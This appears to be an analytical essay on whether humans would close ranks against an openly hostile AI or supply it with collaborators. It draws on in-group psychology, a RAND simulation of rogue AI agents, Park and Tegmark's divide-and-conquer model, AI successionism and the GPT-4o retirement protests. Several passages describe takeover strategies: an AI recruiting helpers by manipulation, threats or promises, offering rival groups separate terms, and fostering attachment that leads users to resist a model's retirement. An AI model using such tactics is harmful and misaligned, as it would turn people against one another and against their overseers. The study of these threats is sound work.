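# Would humans stand together against a hostile AI? Solidarity, stigma and backlash as limits on collaboration

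## The question and the ideas it rests on

If an AI system turned openly against humanity, some people might choose to help it, but nobody knows how many. Revulsion at the idea, loyalty to other humans and fear of punishment might leave the AI with almost no human helpers, or they might deter nearly everyone and still leave enough helpers to matter.

A hostile AI here means a misaligned one, which pursues aims its makers and the public did not intend and would reject. An AI takeover would happen if such a system, or a group of them, gained lasting control over human societies against people's will. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the essayist Holden Karnofsky describes defeat as people being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". He argues that AI systems no cleverer than humans could do this through sheer numbers. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level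 system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Early on, though, people who recognized the danger could shut down the places where most of the copies ran. Karnofsky presents human allies as one way for the AIs to get through that period, so the number of allies matters.

### Who counts as a collaborator

A knowing collaborator, or defector, is a person who helps a hostile AI while aware that it is acting against other humans. Karnofsky writes that an AI might gain human help through manipulation, deception, threats, or genuine promises of better treatment once it is in charge. Someone deceived into thinking they work for an ordinary company is not a knowing collaborator, however the AI uses their work. A person who knowingly helps because of a threat does meet the definition, though they act out of fear rather than disloyalty.

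An ordinary user who asks a chatbot to check a tax form may add to its maker's income, but is not helping the chatbot against anyone. Counting such users as collaborators would make the total enormous without measuring loyalty.

The distinction between knowing and unknowing helpers matters because loyalty and fear of punishment deter only people who know what they are doing. Even perfect human solidarity would not stop an AI that worked entirely through people it had fooled. Karnofsky also thinks it quite possible that people would see AIs gathering resources and behaving badly while the scale of the threat stayed unclear. An *openly* hostile AI is therefore the case in which human solidarity is most likely to work. If the threat were less clear, many helpers would only partly know what they were doing, and could tell themselves that the warnings were exaggerated.

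As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. Many systems work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, sometimes in large teams, and the methods for monitoring them are imperfect. A hostile system could in principle reach many people, perhaps for some time before anyone noticed. But no openly hostile AI has yet tested human loyalty, so all the evidence is by analogy, from laboratory groups, wartime occupations, machine-breaking and the way people treat AI systems that are not attacking them.

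### From sympathy to success

Before a collaborator makes a difference, they usually have to feel some sympathy for the AI or its cause, then become privately willing to help, then act, and then succeed in improving the AI's chances. People can skip steps (a bribe or a threat can produce action without any sympathy), but the sequence helps in interpreting the evidence. A survey showing that people are fond of their chatbots measures sympathy at most, while court records from a war cover only the actions that came to light.

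The losses between steps multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a hundred sympathized, one in a hundred of those was willing to help, and one in a hundred of the willing acted. A population of a billion would then contain ten million sympathizers, a hundred thousand willing helpers and a thousand active ones. A thousand people is a tiny share of a billion, but their importance depends on who they are. A few of them might hold pivotal positions, which are posts whose holders can change the outcome of a conflict alone or with a few others.

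Four forces might keep the number of collaborators down. The first to act is a preference for fellow humans. If people side with humanity as readily as they side with their own nation or team, they should have little sympathy for an AI's cause, and those who felt some would still be reluctant to harm their own side. This preference could block sympathy and, to a lesser degree, willingness to help. It protects less against threats, which do not depend on anyone liking the AI.

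Punishing traitors mainly deters people who are willing to collaborate from acting on that willingness, without changing their private feelings. Punishment includes formal penalties, like those in the purges of collaborators after the Second World War, and stigma, the loss of standing a person suffers for being linked with something others disapprove of. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, a founding text in the social psychology of groups, observed that the shame attached to the word "traitor" grows with the intensity of the conflict, and that people in a fierce conflict find it extremely hard even to conceive of changing sides. That is encouraging for anyone counting on human solidarity. But a person who expected the AI to win would have less reason to fear punishment, because humans might no longer be in a position to impose it.

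Organized opposition to AI, such as laws, protests, strikes or sabotage, could matter most at the last step, by limiting the damage a collaborator does. A collaborator would be able to do less in a society that had already kept AI systems out of its most sensitive institutions, and people on the alert could undo some of the damage. Opposition might also prevent some collaboration by making it harder to help the AI. Much of this would have to be in place before the crisis.

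The remaining force is distrust of the machine. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion when people prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even though the algorithm does as well or better. An AI that recruits people with promises needs them to believe those promises, so distrust could stop someone who is tempted from collaborating. The experiments on algorithm aversion mostly concern forecasts and advice, so applying the idea to collaboration with a hostile AI is a large extrapolation.

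### In-group favoritism

The case for expecting loyalty to humans draws on a large body of research on in-group favoritism, the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. Earlier theories traced hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest, such as competition for land or jobs. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested whether people would discriminate without such a conflict. He described the first results in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970.

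The first participants were 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, in groups of eight, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. *Minimal Group Effect*, a textbook chapter by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, says the researchers asked participants to guess how many dots appeared on a screen or to say whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, supposedly based on his answers but in fact at random. Each boy next worked through a set of tables, choosing how to split money between other participants. He knew the recipients only by code number and group, and could award nothing to himself. These are called "minimal group" experiments because the groups had no history and never met as groups.

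The boys favored their own group anyway. They often gave up money for their own side to stay ahead of the other. To take invented sums, one option might give 12 to a member of the boy's own group and 12 to an outsider, while another gave 8 and 2. The first gives both of them more money, but the second puts the boy's own group ahead. Tajfel and Turner reported that when participants favored their own group, the size of the lead mattered more to them than the group's total. Fairness also influenced their choices and limited the favoritism. Later experiments found the same favoritism even when the researchers told participants that the groups had been formed at random.

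Tajfel and Turner explained this by self-esteem. People take part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to compare well with others. This implies that people who get little satisfaction from belonging to a group will try to improve its standing or leave it, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that humans would stick together. Tajfel and Turner also cited studies in which members of low-status groups disparaged their own group and thought well of the dominant one. They connected this pattern with rankings that everyone had come to accept. Humans who came to regard AI systems as their rightful superiors might behave in the same way.

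*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) reports an online version of the experiment with 1,850 people. In each main decision, a participant could either take the most money available or give up a little so that another player gained more. The odds of choosing the generous option were about four and a half times as high when the other player belonged to the participant's own group. Favoritism appeared in every country, though its strength varied considerably, and it tended to be stronger where government was less effective. The groups were slightly less minimal than Tajfel's, because participants first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus. Participants who were more generous in general also discriminated more between the groups.

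Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton of four decades of experiments. It found more discrimination when members of a group felt that they shared a common fate, heard appeals to loyalty, or believed that the other group was immoral. An openly hostile AI would presumably create all three conditions. Most of the samples in the review came from rich Western countries, often from university students, a gap that the 20-country study only begins to fill.

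There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these experiments. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) argues that the design makes bias look more clear-cut and more general than it is. Participants cannot reward merit, need or past kindness, because they know nothing about the recipients except their group. The payoff tables draw attention to the contrast between the groups, and people who realize they are in an experiment may do what they think the researcher wants. Tajfel and Turner had anticipated the last objection. Reports collected after the sessions showed that very few participants had guessed the hypothesis, and those few did not always act in line with it. They also asked why a mere hint about groups should produce competition so much more easily than cooperation or an even split. That seems a fair reply to the last objection, but it does not address the complaint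 that the design is unrealistic.

The size of the temptation is probably a bigger problem in applying these experiments to AI. Tajfel's boys had nothing to gain personally by favoring the other side, and the participants in the 20-country study stood to lose only a small part of their earnings by being generous. Neither experiment tested what people do when the outsider offers them safety, wealth or power. The outsiders were also human, so the experiments could not show whether people treat "human" and "AI" as two groups in the same way.

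### A common in-group identity

Humans usually think of themselves as members of nations, religions and parties rather than as one group. Many of these groups dislike each other, and an AI could look for helpers among people who hate a human rival more than they fear it. Loyalty to humanity would restrain these people only if their narrower groups came to matter less to them for a time. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common in-group identity model describes how that could happen. When members of rival groups come to see themselves as one larger group, they should extend the favoritism they reserved for their own side to their former rivals.

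Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested the idea on 360 students. Teams of three first worked on a survival puzzle, ranking objects salvaged from an imagined plane crash in a Minnesota winter. Pairs of teams then met under one of three conditions. In the first, each team kept its name, sat on its own side of the table and competed against the other for a chance to win ten dollars. In the second, members of the two teams sat in alternate seats, chose a single new name and worked out a joint answer. In the third, the researchers broke up the teams and treated everyone as an individual.

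Afterwards the students rated one another on a seven-point scale for qualities such as honesty and likability. Where the teams had stayed separate, students rated their original teammates about half a point above the others (5.80 against 5.31). In the merged groups the gap shrank to less than a fifth of a point (5.71 against 5.54), mainly because ratings of the former outsiders rose. Treating people as individuals also narrowed the gap, but largely because ratings of old teammates fell. When asked whom they would elect as leader if the crash were real, 62 percent of students in the separate teams chose themselves or someone else from their original team, compared with 44 percent in the merged groups.

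The experiment bears directly on a hostile AI because it gave each merged group an outside rival. The researchers told its members that they had to beat another group of six, supposedly working elsewhere on campus. But the experiment cannot show how much the rival contributed, because the merged groups also had mixed seating, a shared name and a joint task, and they heard that they had won before they rated anyone. Gaertner and colleagues acknowledged that they had changed many things at once. The participants were also students who had known their teams for only a few minutes and had none of the grievances that divide nations.

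Psychologists use "panhumanism" to mean a feeling of closeness with all humans regardless of race, religion or country. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, proposed that robots could strengthen this feeling, because the differences between humans look small when compared with a machine. They contrasted this with older conflict theories, which predict that when robots take jobs, human groups fight harder over what remains. A hostile AI might cause both reactions, since it would be an obvious common enemy but could also leave rival countries competing for safety or for better terms from the AI.

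## The case that people would close ranks

On the hopeful view, a hostile AI would find few helpers because its victory would leave almost nobody better off. In a civil war, each side includes people who expect to gain if it wins, such as separatists or officers who want to run the country. A hostile AI would lack such supporters. If it meant to take control from all humans, presidents would lose their power and dissidents would lose any hope of gaining it. People in rival countries would also lose, which would give them an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

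### Why few people would take the AI's side

The argument does not require the AI to kill everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that even a takeover that people survived would leave them without power and would probably make the future much worse. But its definition of takeover excludes an AI that gains power by trading with people and largely keeps its side of the deals. Such an AI might have plenty of contented partners. So the claim that a takeover would harm nearly everyone is partly true by definition, and it is most convincing for an AI that relies on force or fraud.

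A person could still gain from helping a hostile AI that harms everyone, if their help barely changes the outcome and the reward is large. Optimists can reasonably reply that the reward would be a promise from a system that had just turned on the people who built it, and that nobody could enforce the promise once the system had won. Unlike a soldier thinking of defecting to a foreign army, the person also couldn't find out how earlier defectors had been treated.

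Hardly anyone is preparing to resist an AI today, but this is weak evidence about what people would do in a crisis. In revolutions, people often start fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them and that they have a chance. Someone who would never protest alone may join a crowd of a thousand, and by joining makes it a little safer for the next person. An open attack by an AI could start this process in many countries at once. But humanity has a patchy record on other global problems, even though nearly everyone would gain from solving those too.

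Optimists can also point to the general contempt for traitors. An old saying holds that rulers love treason but hate the traitor, but a study reported by Boston 25 News suggests that people who profit from a betrayal don't necessarily think less of the betrayer. Participants read about people who had or had not betrayed someone, in settings that included friendship, romance and intelligence work, and rated how far they would trust them on a seven-point scale. They gave higher ratings to people who had betrayed nobody, but rated betrayers about as trustworthy as those people when the betrayal had benefited the participants themselves.

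That weakens the optimistic view less than it might seem to. If people judge a traitor by what the treason did to them, and a takeover would harm nearly everyone, nearly everyone would have a reason to condemn those who helped it. The exceptions would be people who shared in the collaborator's reward, such as a family the AI had agreed to protect.

Some people might oppose a hostile AI simply because it is a machine. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) partly blames prejudice for people's willingness to treat AIs as outsiders: "some recoil from the very idea of a metal mind". Hanson is criticizing this reaction, but it would presumably make it harder for the AI to recruit people.

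### American officials in a simulated AI attack

Exercises at RAND, an American research organization, give some idea of how quickly a hostile AI could change who counts as an enemy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario, the first in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. According to the report, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

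The scenario opened with a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in game time, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

Participants' plans for dealing with China depended almost entirely on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they thought an effective response would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw these plans as incompatible. In two of the runs, participants at first worried that the public would panic, but once they knew that AI agents were to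 blame, they wanted to understand how ordinary people might act against the threat themselves.

This is encouraging, since participants came to see China, the main rival of the United States, as a necessary partner once they knew the enemy was an AI. But nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercises could not show whether it would have agreed. The AI agents also never communicated or offered anyone anything, so no participant had a chance to change sides. And cooperation depended on knowing who had attacked. Before participants knew this, war with China was one of their options.

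People may fail to cooperate even when everyone can see that they share an interest. RAND's newsletter article *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the position of the United States and China to the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, two arrested partners cannot communicate, and each may betray the other in the hope of going free, though both would do better if both kept quiet. According to the RAND study the article describes, each country might race to build artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, for fear of what would happen if it slowed down. The article is about building AI rather than fighting it, but countries under attack could face similar choices, for instance over which should shut down its data centers first.

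### Park and Tegmark's model

Whether people act on a shared interest depends partly on what each of them must give up to unite and how much they think uniting would help. Park and Tegmark (2023) modeled this mathematically in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They imagined a conflict between a "pro-human movement", which wants to limit AI to uses that support human workers rather than replace them, and an "AI replacement movement", which opposes such limits.

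The model uses three numbers to describe the two sides. The pro-human side has *m* separate parts and the AI side has *n*, so *m* = 1 means the pro-human side is completely united. The total strength of the AI side divided by that of the pro-human side is *s*, so if *s* = 2, the AI side is twice as strong. Strength includes money, people, public support and morale.

The two sides then fight a series of battles, in a process mathematicians call a gambler's ruin. The pro-human side starts with *m* chips and the AI side with *n*. The winner of each battle takes one chip from the loser, and they fight until one side has none left.

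Only one part of each side fights at a time. Each pro-human part has 1/*m* of its side's strength, and each part on the AI side has 1/*n* of a total that is *s* times as large. Park and Tegmark assumed that the chance of winning a battle is proportional to strength, which gives the pro-human side a chance of 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*) in each battle. Splitting up therefore gives a side more chips but makes it weaker every time it fights. The chance that the pro-human side wins the whole conflict is

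q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

When *sm*/*n* is exactly 1, each side is equally likely to win each battle. The formula then gives 0/0, and the correct value is *m*/(*m* + *n*).

Suppose that the AI side has ten parts. These are the results when it is twice as strong as the pro-human side, and when it is four times as strong:

| Pro-human parts (m) | Chance of winning each battle, s = 2 | Chance of winning overall, s = 2 | Chance of winning overall, s = 4 |
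|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 | about one in a million |

A pro-human side facing an opponent twice its strength has a good chance of winning if it is united and almost none if it has split into ten groups. Park and Tegmark proved that when *s* is large enough, complete unity is best and the chance of winning falls toward zero as the side divides further. The proof also covers versions of the model in which luck matters more or less, or in which attackers or defenders have an advantage.

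With *n* = 10, full unity is best only when *s* is above about 2.5. At *s* = 2, the opponent is weak enough that two parts do slightly better than one, because a side with a single chip is finished if it loses the first battle, while a side with two still has one in reserve.

### When a member refuses to unite

The second half of the model deals with whether the parts will actually join together. Suppose the pro-human side is in *m*₀ parts and is considering a merger into a smaller number, *m*₁. Each member would have to pay a cost *c* at once. If the side goes on to win, each member receives a benefit *b* in every future period. People care less about benefits that are further off, and the model represents this with a discount rate *r*, which makes the whole stream of benefits worth *b*/(e^r − 1) today. A member refuses the merger if

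(1/(e^r − 1)) × (b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀)) < 1

Members refuse to merge when the value of winning, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is less than what they would have to give up. If *n* = 10 and *s* = 2, merging five parts into one would raise the chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.80. A member would then agree if winning were worth more than about 2.1 times what they would have to give up.

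Park and Tegmark used the condition to define five weaknesses that could stop a movement from uniting. Myopic members have a high *r*, so they care much more about the present than the future. In the example, someone with a discount rate of 0.05 per period would join if each period's benefit were about a ninth of the cost, while someone with a rate of 1 would want a benefit more than three and a half times the cost. Naive members underestimate how much they would lose if the other side won, so *b* looks small to them compared with *c*. Collaborationist members think they would be better off if the AI side won, which makes *b* negative. They refuse to join whatever the other values are, even if the cost is zero.

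Defeatist and complacent members misjudge *s*. Defeatists think the opponent is so strong that their side will lose whether or not it unites. If members in the example believed that *s* was 20, they would put the chance of winning at about one in two thousand with full unity and at almost nothing without it. They would then join only if the benefits of winning were worth roughly two thousand times what they would give up by joining. Complacent members think the opponent is so weak that their side will win without their help.

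These weaknesses help to explain why an open attack might unite people who had ignored earlier warnings. People could hardly stay naive or complacent about an AI that was shutting down power stations, and myopia might matter less because the harm would be immediate. But defeatism could easily get worse. Smith and colleagues report that many participants in the RAND exercises said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario. They kept looking for a response, but they were playing officials whose job was to find one. Members of the public who came to the same conclusion might prefer to avoid drawing attention to themselves. So people would be most likely to close ranks against an AI that was obviously dangerous and also looked beatable.

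### How far the model supports the optimists

Park and Tegmark tried to explain why people had done so little to resist replacement by AI, and their main answer was that future victims were not supporting current ones. The opponents in the model are companies and their allies, so its collaborationists can be people who just expect to do well out of AI. The paper gives the example of specialists on salaries of up to $900,000 who build systems to do other people's jobs. These specialists are not knowingly helping a hostile AI, and many of them might be among the first to fight one.

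The choice of *n* also matters more in a war with an AI. Ten parts may reasonably describe an industry whose companies compete with each other, but many copies of one AI system might act more like a single body. With *n* = 1 and *s* still at 2, a fully united human side would win only one time in three, compared with four times in five in the table, though unity would still be the best arrangement.

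A larger problem for the optimists is that the model shows people can benefit from uniting, not that they will. Park and Tegmark found conditions under which unanimous agreement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. But under the same rules, unanimous refusal is also an equilibrium, because one person's agreement changes nothing if everyone else refuses. People would still need some way to move from refusal to agreement, such as a leader they trusted or a first group willing to act before it knew that others would follow.

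The model assumes that every member must agree, which lets one collaborator block the whole coalition. Because this is an assumption, the paper is not evidence that a single traitor can prevent people from uniting. Real alliances often go ahead without reluctant members, and a country can fight a war without its traitors' consent. The rule therefore exaggerates the harm a collaborator can do by refusing to join, but the model leaves out every other way a collaborator could do harm. It also treats all the parts of a side as equally strong, so it cannot represent the damage that one person in a pivotal position might do.

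But the unanimity rule also makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality, because it rules out free riding. Each member knows that the merger will fail if they refuse, so they weigh their own sacrifice against the full improvement in the chance of winning. In a real conflict among billions of people, the coalition would go ahead even if any one person refused, so an ordinary person could stay at home, avoid the sacrifice and still benefit if the others won. Someone who hates the AI may be just as tempted to do this as someone who has mixed feelings. Free riders are not collaborators, but a large number of them would leave the resistance weaker than the near-universal interest in stopping the AI would suggest.

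Park and Tegmark offered historical examples as preliminary support. In Napoleon's first Italian campaign, 38,000 French troops beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians by dealing with the two armies separately. In North Africa during the Second World War, 36,000 British troops defeated an Italian force of 150,000, whose camps were too far apart to help each other. These examples support the claim that divided forces are vulnerable. They are much weaker evidence that a common threat brings people together, since Piedmont and Austria had a common enemy and still lost. Park and Tegmark also chose cases that fit the model, without counting those in which divided forces won or united ones lost.

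The most hopeful of their examples comes from the dispute over AI itself. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, won significant protections against AI after a strike of 146 days. Justine Bateman, a member who also advised on AI, had argued during the strike that the unions would not have the same leverage in three years' time. The writers were already organized in a union, though, and AI was threatening their own jobs. Park and Tegmark revised their paper that December. (The revised text swaps *m* and *n* at one point and in one sentence gets the effect of *r* backwards, but the equations are right.)

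## The case that enough people would defect

People who expect defections can accept that a takeover might harm nearly everyone and that nearly everyone might oppose it. If one person in a million were willing to help, that would still be about eight thousand people worldwide. On this view, how much people differ matters more than how the average person feels, because the AI's helpers would come from the extremes of opinion.

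### Open supporters

Some people might know or suspect that an AI was trying to take over and support it anyway. Discussions of AI takeover usually cover two other cases. Either the AI acts alone, because it is strong enough or because approaching anyone would risk discovery, or it manipulates people who would stop helping if they understood its aim. In both cases, the assumption is that humans who knew the truth would side with humanity. Exposing the AI's plans could counter manipulation, but it would not stop people who supported the AI knowingly.

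Some people might willingly support a hostile AI because they share its goal, and others because they are attached to the AI itself and care little about its goal. In one version of a stock example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's nuclear weapons to force everyone to work for it. One person might support it because they believe a single owner of all the weapons would end war. Another might find the paperclips pointless but still help because the AI had been their closest companion for years. A person could also have both motives. Other people would help for pay or out of fear, and they might well outnumber both kinds of willing supporter.

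### Sharing the AI's goal

Some people welcome the idea of AI replacing humanity. The news site Vox defined these "successionists" as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes this definition but argues that the label is too narrow, because many more people in the technology industry want some kind of "posthuman" to take over from our species. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that some utilitarians at AI companies, who judge outcomes by total happiness, might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

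A few eminent people have talked this way in public. Richard Sutton, who in 2025 won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, compares AIs to children whose parents should not want to switch them off. An interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", which falls well short of offering to help them.

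Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) tries to explain why the belief that AI *should* replace humans spreads, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could destroy humanity, and they build it anyway. This is uncomfortable, since "almost no-one sees themselves as the villains". People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned to think of new technology as progress. The belief that AI should replace us removes all of this discomfort and lets builders see themselves as heroes. Kulveit thinks most people settle for milder justifications, such as the idea that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. But the pressure should grow as powerful AI gets closer, and it should be greatest among the people nearest to the work.

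Estimates of how many people hold such views are poor. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handing control to an AI, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing the estimate in an essay, so it deserves caution.

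Not all of these people are likely collaborators, either. Supporters of a handover generally hope for a benevolent AI, and one that was attacking people would seem unlikely to be benevolent. Torres notes that many people who favor posthumans want existing people to be transformed into them. Those supporters have as much to lose from a hostile AI as anyone else. The pessimist's best reply is that even a few collaborators could matter, because so many of these people work at the companies that build the systems.

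Someone could also side with an AI because they feared other humans more. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that rule by a person or small group who had used AI to seize power could plausibly be worse than rule by the AI. Its main reason is that current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people, although it concedes that future training could make them less so. The essay treats AI takeover as a serious risk and does not argue for helping one. But someone who thought the only choice was between a dictator and an AI might use the same reasoning to justify collaboration, and would probably not feel disloyal to humanity.

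### Attachment to the AI itself

The best evidence about attachment comes from users of GPT-4o, a warm-mannered model that OpenAI replaced as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o described the old model as a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors cold and soulless. The protest led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users. One researcher warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and considered the attachment itself a safety problem.

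*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines what the campaigners wrote. Some credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. One user believed their companion, a character called Rui, could not exist on any other model. Another listed "my faith in humanity" among the things lost with GPT-4o, so for that person at least, losing the model had become a grievance against people.

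But these users were petitioning a company about a product. They harmed nobody, and the model they defended was not attacking anyone. The case of Rui also suggests that this kind of loyalty doesn't transfer easily. Someone who loves one AI character has no particular reason to help a different system, and might even fight it to protect the first. The danger would be greatest if the hostile AI were the companion itself, or could convincingly pose as it.

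Kulveit writes that some GPT-4o characters had already persuaded people to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, and expects AI systems to become more persuasive. But those who argue that attachment will produce traitors admit they cannot quantify the effect. Researchers would need to study many private conversations with companion chatbots, preferably over years, and most users would rather not share them. Even then, the results might not apply to a much more capable AI. Preventing the attachment would also be difficult, since a ban on humanlike AI would be unpopular and hard to enforce.

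### Humanity has never been one side

The historical argument for defection is based on the fact that humans have never fought as a single side. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the Spanish conquest of Mexico to show how a small force can exploit this. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, his army had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly one percent of it was Spanish. The local warriors came from peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, who resented Aztec power and did not think of themselves as "natives" who owed each other loyalty against foreigners.

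In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, win a battle, gain allies from the victory and use them in the next battle. Kokotajlo therefore suggests picturing humans against other humans who have AI advisers, instead of the usual humans against robots. In that scenario, the humans with AI advisers win, and by the end the advisers are in charge.

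A hostile power can also offer different groups different terms. It might offer one group protection against a neighbor, another a share of the spoils, and a third a promise to leave it alone. Each group would compare its offer with what it expected to get by fighting on, rather than with what all humans could achieve together.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country values a human victory at 100 and a defeat at nothing, and thinks that humans have a 60 percent chance of winning if everyone resists. Resisting is then worth 60. The AI offers terms that the country values at 15, after allowing for the likelihood that the AI will break its word. The country refuses. Now suppose that a rival, which hates its neighbors more than it fears the AI, changes sides, and the chance of a human victory falls to 10 percent. Resisting is now worth only 10, and the same offer looks attractive. So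 one defection can cause others, just as one protester can encourage others to join a crowd. (The example ignores what the remaining humans might do to a country that changed sides.)

People might collaborate with an AI despite the risk of betrayal. Kokotajlo says that the Spanish later violated their treaties and took control of the whole region, including their allies' land. A commenter on the talk adds that the Tlaxcalans kept a favored status under Spanish rule. If both are right, a group might do badly out of collaboration but still do better than its neighbors. An AI could also keep its early promises while humans could still punish it for breaking them. Potential allies would then see a good record, but they could not tell whether the AI was honest or planned to cheat them after it had won.

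The conquests are an imperfect guide. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, calls the cases suggestive rather than proof. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, though Kokotajlo thinks it mainly created chaos that the Spanish could exploit. He also points out that plague played no part in Afonso's conquest of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Many city-states stayed loyal to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans also had little reason to expect the Spanish to be a worse overlord than the one they knew, whereas people today have heard warnings about hostile machines for decades. Still, the cases show that people's hatred of a neighbor can outweigh their fear of an outsider, even one who turns out to be more dangerous.

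### Giving up, and not knowing

People who think defeat is certain often stop resisting, as the defeatists in Park and Tegmark's model do. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome but saw no alternative "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point". Kulveit gives a public example from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who wrote that people can only choose whether to hasten the coming technological revolution or let others start it. None of them was talking about helping an AI that had attacked people, and resignation is not the same as collaboration. But a resigned person would probably help in return for less, because they would think the cause was already lost.

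The threat might also be unclear, so some helpers wouldn't see themselves as traitors. Participants in the RAND exercises never learned why the AI agents had attacked. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted better ways to tell an accident from a deliberate attack and to understand what goals a rogue AI might have. A helper could use the same uncertainty to argue that the AI meant no harm.

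The confusion would be worse if both sides had AI systems. In the online discussion *Why do they collude with each other*, one contributor argues that once AIs are capable enough, humans probably couldn't tell which groups of them are misaligned. Each group could accuse the others and claim to be defending humanity. People loyal to humanity could then back a misaligned group in good faith and end up fighting for it without knowingly collaborating.

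### Two allied views

Some pessimists think that stigma hides sympathizers without reducing their number. Williams says that support for a handover is mainstream in some circles close to the AI companies but extremely unpopular with the public, which gives supporters a reason to keep quiet. When people publicly state views that differ from their private ones, which economists and political scientists call preference falsification, outsiders can't tell a false denial from a true one. Shortly before Williams wrote, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had denied that he or the company supports handover. Williams does not believe the denial, citing Amodei's earlier writing and statements by other leaders of the company. But Amodei may have meant it, and a theory that treats denials as evidence of concealment would be very hard to disprove.

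Others think public opinion hardly matters because the AI would need so few helpers. If a handful of people in pivotal positions could decide the outcome, it would make little difference whether one person in a thousand or one in a million sympathized with the AI. This argument doesn't assume that there are hidden sympathizers, only that the few who help would include people in those positions.

### What the two camps disagree about

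The optimists and the pessimists agree that most people would not want a hostile AI to win. They disagree on six questions:

- How strong is the preference for humans over AI? Optimists expect it to hold even against large rewards and long companionship. Pessimists think it is weak in some people and missing in a few.
- Will distrust of AI last? People may become more trusting as the systems get better and more familiar.
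- Do stigma and punishment deter people from helping, or do they mostly teach sympathizers to keep quiet?
- Can public anger at AI become real power, or will it flare up and fade while the technology spreads?
- Does a shared threat unite rival groups, or does each of them look for separate terms?
- How many defectors would be enough? If the AI needed millions, the pessimists would have to be right about ordinary people. If it needed ten, they could be wrong about almost everyone and still be right about the outcome.

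## How strongly do people favor humans over AI?

One way to measure how strongly people prefer humans is to see what they will give up for that preference. Someone might pick a human partner over an equally good machine but switch if the machine offered better pay. Two recent experiments tested this with real money. In one, participants gave supposed AI players a worse deal even though those players behaved exactly like people. In the other, the AI players were more generous than the humans, and after a few rounds people chose them more often.

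### Bargaining with people labeled as AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, asked 2,234 people in the United States to bargain online in groups of three. Each group stayed together for ten rounds and had 12 points to divide in each round. Any two players could settle a round by agreeing on a split and holding to it for ten seconds, and the third could either join them or get nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing after two minutes. Each player received a bonus of up to £3.06, based on one round picked at random.

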